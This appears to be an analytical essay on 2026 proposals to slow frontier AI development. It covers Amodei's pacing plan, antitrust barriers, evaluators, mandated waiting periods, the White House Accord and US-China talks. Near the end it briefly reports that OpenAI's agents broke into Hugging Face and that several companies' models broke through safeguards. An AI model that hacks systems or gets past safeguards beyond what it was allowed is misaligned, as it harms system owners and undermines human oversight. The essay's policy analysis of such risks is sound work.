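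Redactions matter less for those jobs as well. Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat that METR's heavily redacted November investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators, but the same conflict over trade secrets could arise with the evaluators too. A rival deciding whether to keep pacing needs to know if Anthropic has kept its promise, and METR could report this without revealing how Anthropic improves its models. The rival would also need evaluators inside every other company in the agreement.

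### The antitrust obstacle

In the plan's second step, companies in democracies would agree to limit the rate of progress. American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei admits that some ways of coordinating the pace are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he wants an antitrust waiver.

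Good intentions may not be enough of a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors can't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe private plaintiffs three times their damages.

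The law lets any company slow down by itself, and lets others independently decide to copy it. Companies can also lobby together for a law, and they have more freedom to agree on technical safety standards than on speed. Public announcements that others copy might be enough to get every company to slow down in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where the companies would need a waiver or a law.

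Companies allowed under a waiver to discuss how fast to improve their models could also end up discussing prices. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the September plan by telling AI companies to police themselves without forming a cartel. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting a waiver to training and internal use and having officials attend the talks. A law that applied to every frontier company would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

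### Speed limits and the power to block

Amodei's November essay asks for such a law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, lists its five principles.

- Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
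- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and block any model that passed a threshold without meeting them.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If a company needs 90 days to build each new model with the previous one's help, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to 150–180 days. The effect would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

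A compulsory wait also sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. According to his mathematics, such a minimum rules out infinite growth by a finite date but still allows extremely fast growth. This supports Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who complains in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the proposed policies would still let progress accelerate dramatically. The effect of the wait would depend heavily on whether the agency used its power to extend it.

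Anthropic has imposed a similar wait on itself, but of only 14 days, which would lengthen the cycle in the example from 90 days to 104. The weaker version of premise 4 predicts this gap between 14 days and 60 to 90, since a company accepts less delay alone than it would if its rivals had to wait too. But the gap could have another explanation, because Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may extend it.

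The power to block a model is the most useful part of the plan because the penalty grows with the prize, whereas a fixed fine would have to be raised as the prize grew. Suppose company A races while B paces, and an agency has some chance of catching A and blocking its model, in which case A would lose the whole prize of 10. Racing is no longer worthwhile for A if the chance of being caught is above 30%. If the prize and the losses both grow tenfold, that threshold stays at 30%. If only the prize grows tenfold, the threshold rises to 48%.

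A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The July breach caused far less harm than that. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it, according to UA.News.

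On the day Amodei published his principles, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they could handle the risks of each tier of capability before moving up to it. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

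Perplexity would make a poor trigger because companies calculate it differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits, and because reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI gave no number for the limit, and UA.News notes that OpenAI also didn't explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

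### The White House Accord

The agreement that companies have signed is much looser. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

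Each company promised four layers of control: technical monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or require a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

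None of these four layers slows anyone down, which probably helps explain why Zuckerberg could praise the Accord after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. The Accord may still make failure less likely. It also gives the companies a reason to meet regularly about safety standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps". If Congress later wants to require outside audits, it can start from what the companies have already endorsed.

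### What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

Trump rejected Amodei's September call within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. If both men mean this, they see the race as winner-takes-all, the belief that makes restraint hardest in Roussel and colleagues' model.

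Congress may be more willing to act. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. After November's elections, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If they all backed an AI bill, they would need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators plus up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks supporters will do better with narrower measures that are popular in both parties, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft.

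The Chinese government was hostile too. Hot Air reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered Amodei's call by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper's complaint that the plan would protect an American monopoly. But the Chinese government seems to recognise the danger, since China's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement.

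These statements reject Amodei's terms more clearly than they reject slowing down. His plan would keep advanced chips from China and then ask it to cooperate, which from Beijing's side looks like an agreement to stay behind. The New Indian Express argues that a lagging state stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't increase that fear. The chip controls could therefore make an international agreement harder, but they may also make it safer for American companies to slow down without China, because they lengthen the American lead.

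Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the American and Soviet limits on missiles. The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

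The two governments have agreed to more modest steps. In September they arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. By November they had opened a dialogue on AI and reached an understanding in Shenzhen on military decisions. An incident hotline, like the hotline of 1963, is easy to agree on because neither side gains much by cheating. A promise about military decisions is harder to verify because outsiders can't see how another country's commanders make them. None of these steps limits the pace of AI development, though officials who already talk regularly could negotiate a limit faster if they wanted one.

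### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argues that the companies leading the race should not be the ones to set its pace. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues more harshly that expensive rules would crush small companies and protect Anthropic. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, having raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days before Amodei published his principles.

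Amodei's defenders can reply that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, adds that an industry usually captures its regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is happening in the open and people are wary of AI companies. Amodei writes that nobody should rely entirely on big tech companies to regulate themselves. He and Karpf seem to agree that a public body should decide. The remaining question is how much influence companies should have over its rules.

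A company's motive can't be determined just from its request for a law that binds everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants to slow down would ask for such a law, and so would one that wants to hold back its competitors. The law's proposed terms are better evidence. Testing and evaluators cost about the same for a large company as for a small one, so requiring them favours the incumbents. A required wait before using a more capable model affects the leader first and gives its followers time to catch up.

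Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI would rather judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He likes the November essay, but wrote that the only federal bill the company had supported was its weak October draft. He suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and publicly ask whether Anthropic supports it.

Another risk is that a public regulator could use its power badly. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The plan does require those officials to follow a defined administrative process, which gives some protection against arbitrary decisions. The process wouldn't help much if the government's own priority was to win the race.

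### Whether voluntary terms hold

The February rewrite is the best evidence that voluntary promises weaken under competition. Amodei's answer is what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

OpenAI's quick promise to match the embedded evaluators fits this account. But the mechanism works best for practices that burden a company little compared with what it gains in recruits and reputation. A company that slows down can lose its lead, and no large company has publicly matched Anthropic's 14-day wait.

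The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that even the promise about evaluators has not been entirely kept, because companies had too much intellectual property to hide. He expects risk reports to have the same weakness if the law requires them. Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's law, separate from the scaling policy it actually uses, and he doesn't see how to write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game.

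### Whether pacing is enough

Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that pacing is too weak. He supports most of the November principles but finds the first two, on risk assessment and testing, too weak to be effective, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development until the country has comprehensive rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

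Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is big enough to make the worry about China manageable, and finds no argument in the essay for the claim about safety. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, the two mainly disagree about what is politically possible; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

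The objection about judging models is the hardest to answer, because both the thresholds and the blocking power rely on tests. The speed limit's compulsory wait depends on tests much less, since the agency only has to recognise that a model is significantly more capable than the last one. If the critics are right about testing, the speed limit may be a more reliable safeguard than the other principles, and a wait of 60 to 90 days may be too short.

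### What followed the incidents

Many of the year's steps came soon after a visible failure. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei cited that breach and the acceleration of AI research as his two reasons for the September plan. The Accord requires companies to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ...", as happened in July. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill after several companies' models had broken through safeguards.

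The order of events doesn't prove that the incidents were the cause. Alberto thinks safety became a mainstream concern after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Elections were also approaching. And if Amodei is right that no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay, a company can slow down a little without one.

The limits that nobody accepted have more in common, since each could make a company or country lose its lead. No government agreed to restrict how fast capability grows. No two companies announced a shared limit on training, and none gave an outsider the power to block its models. A company or country can accept evaluators, auditors and hotlines and still keep racing.

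This pattern fits the race models, in which developers become more careful only if their own potential losses grow faster than the prize. The July breach made those losses easier to imagine, but it did little damage, and the prize was growing at the same time, as Anthropic's record share sale showed. One year provides too few cases to test the models properly. After a more damaging incident, companies might accept limits they refused in 2026, or governments might decide that they must not let a rival develop the technology first.
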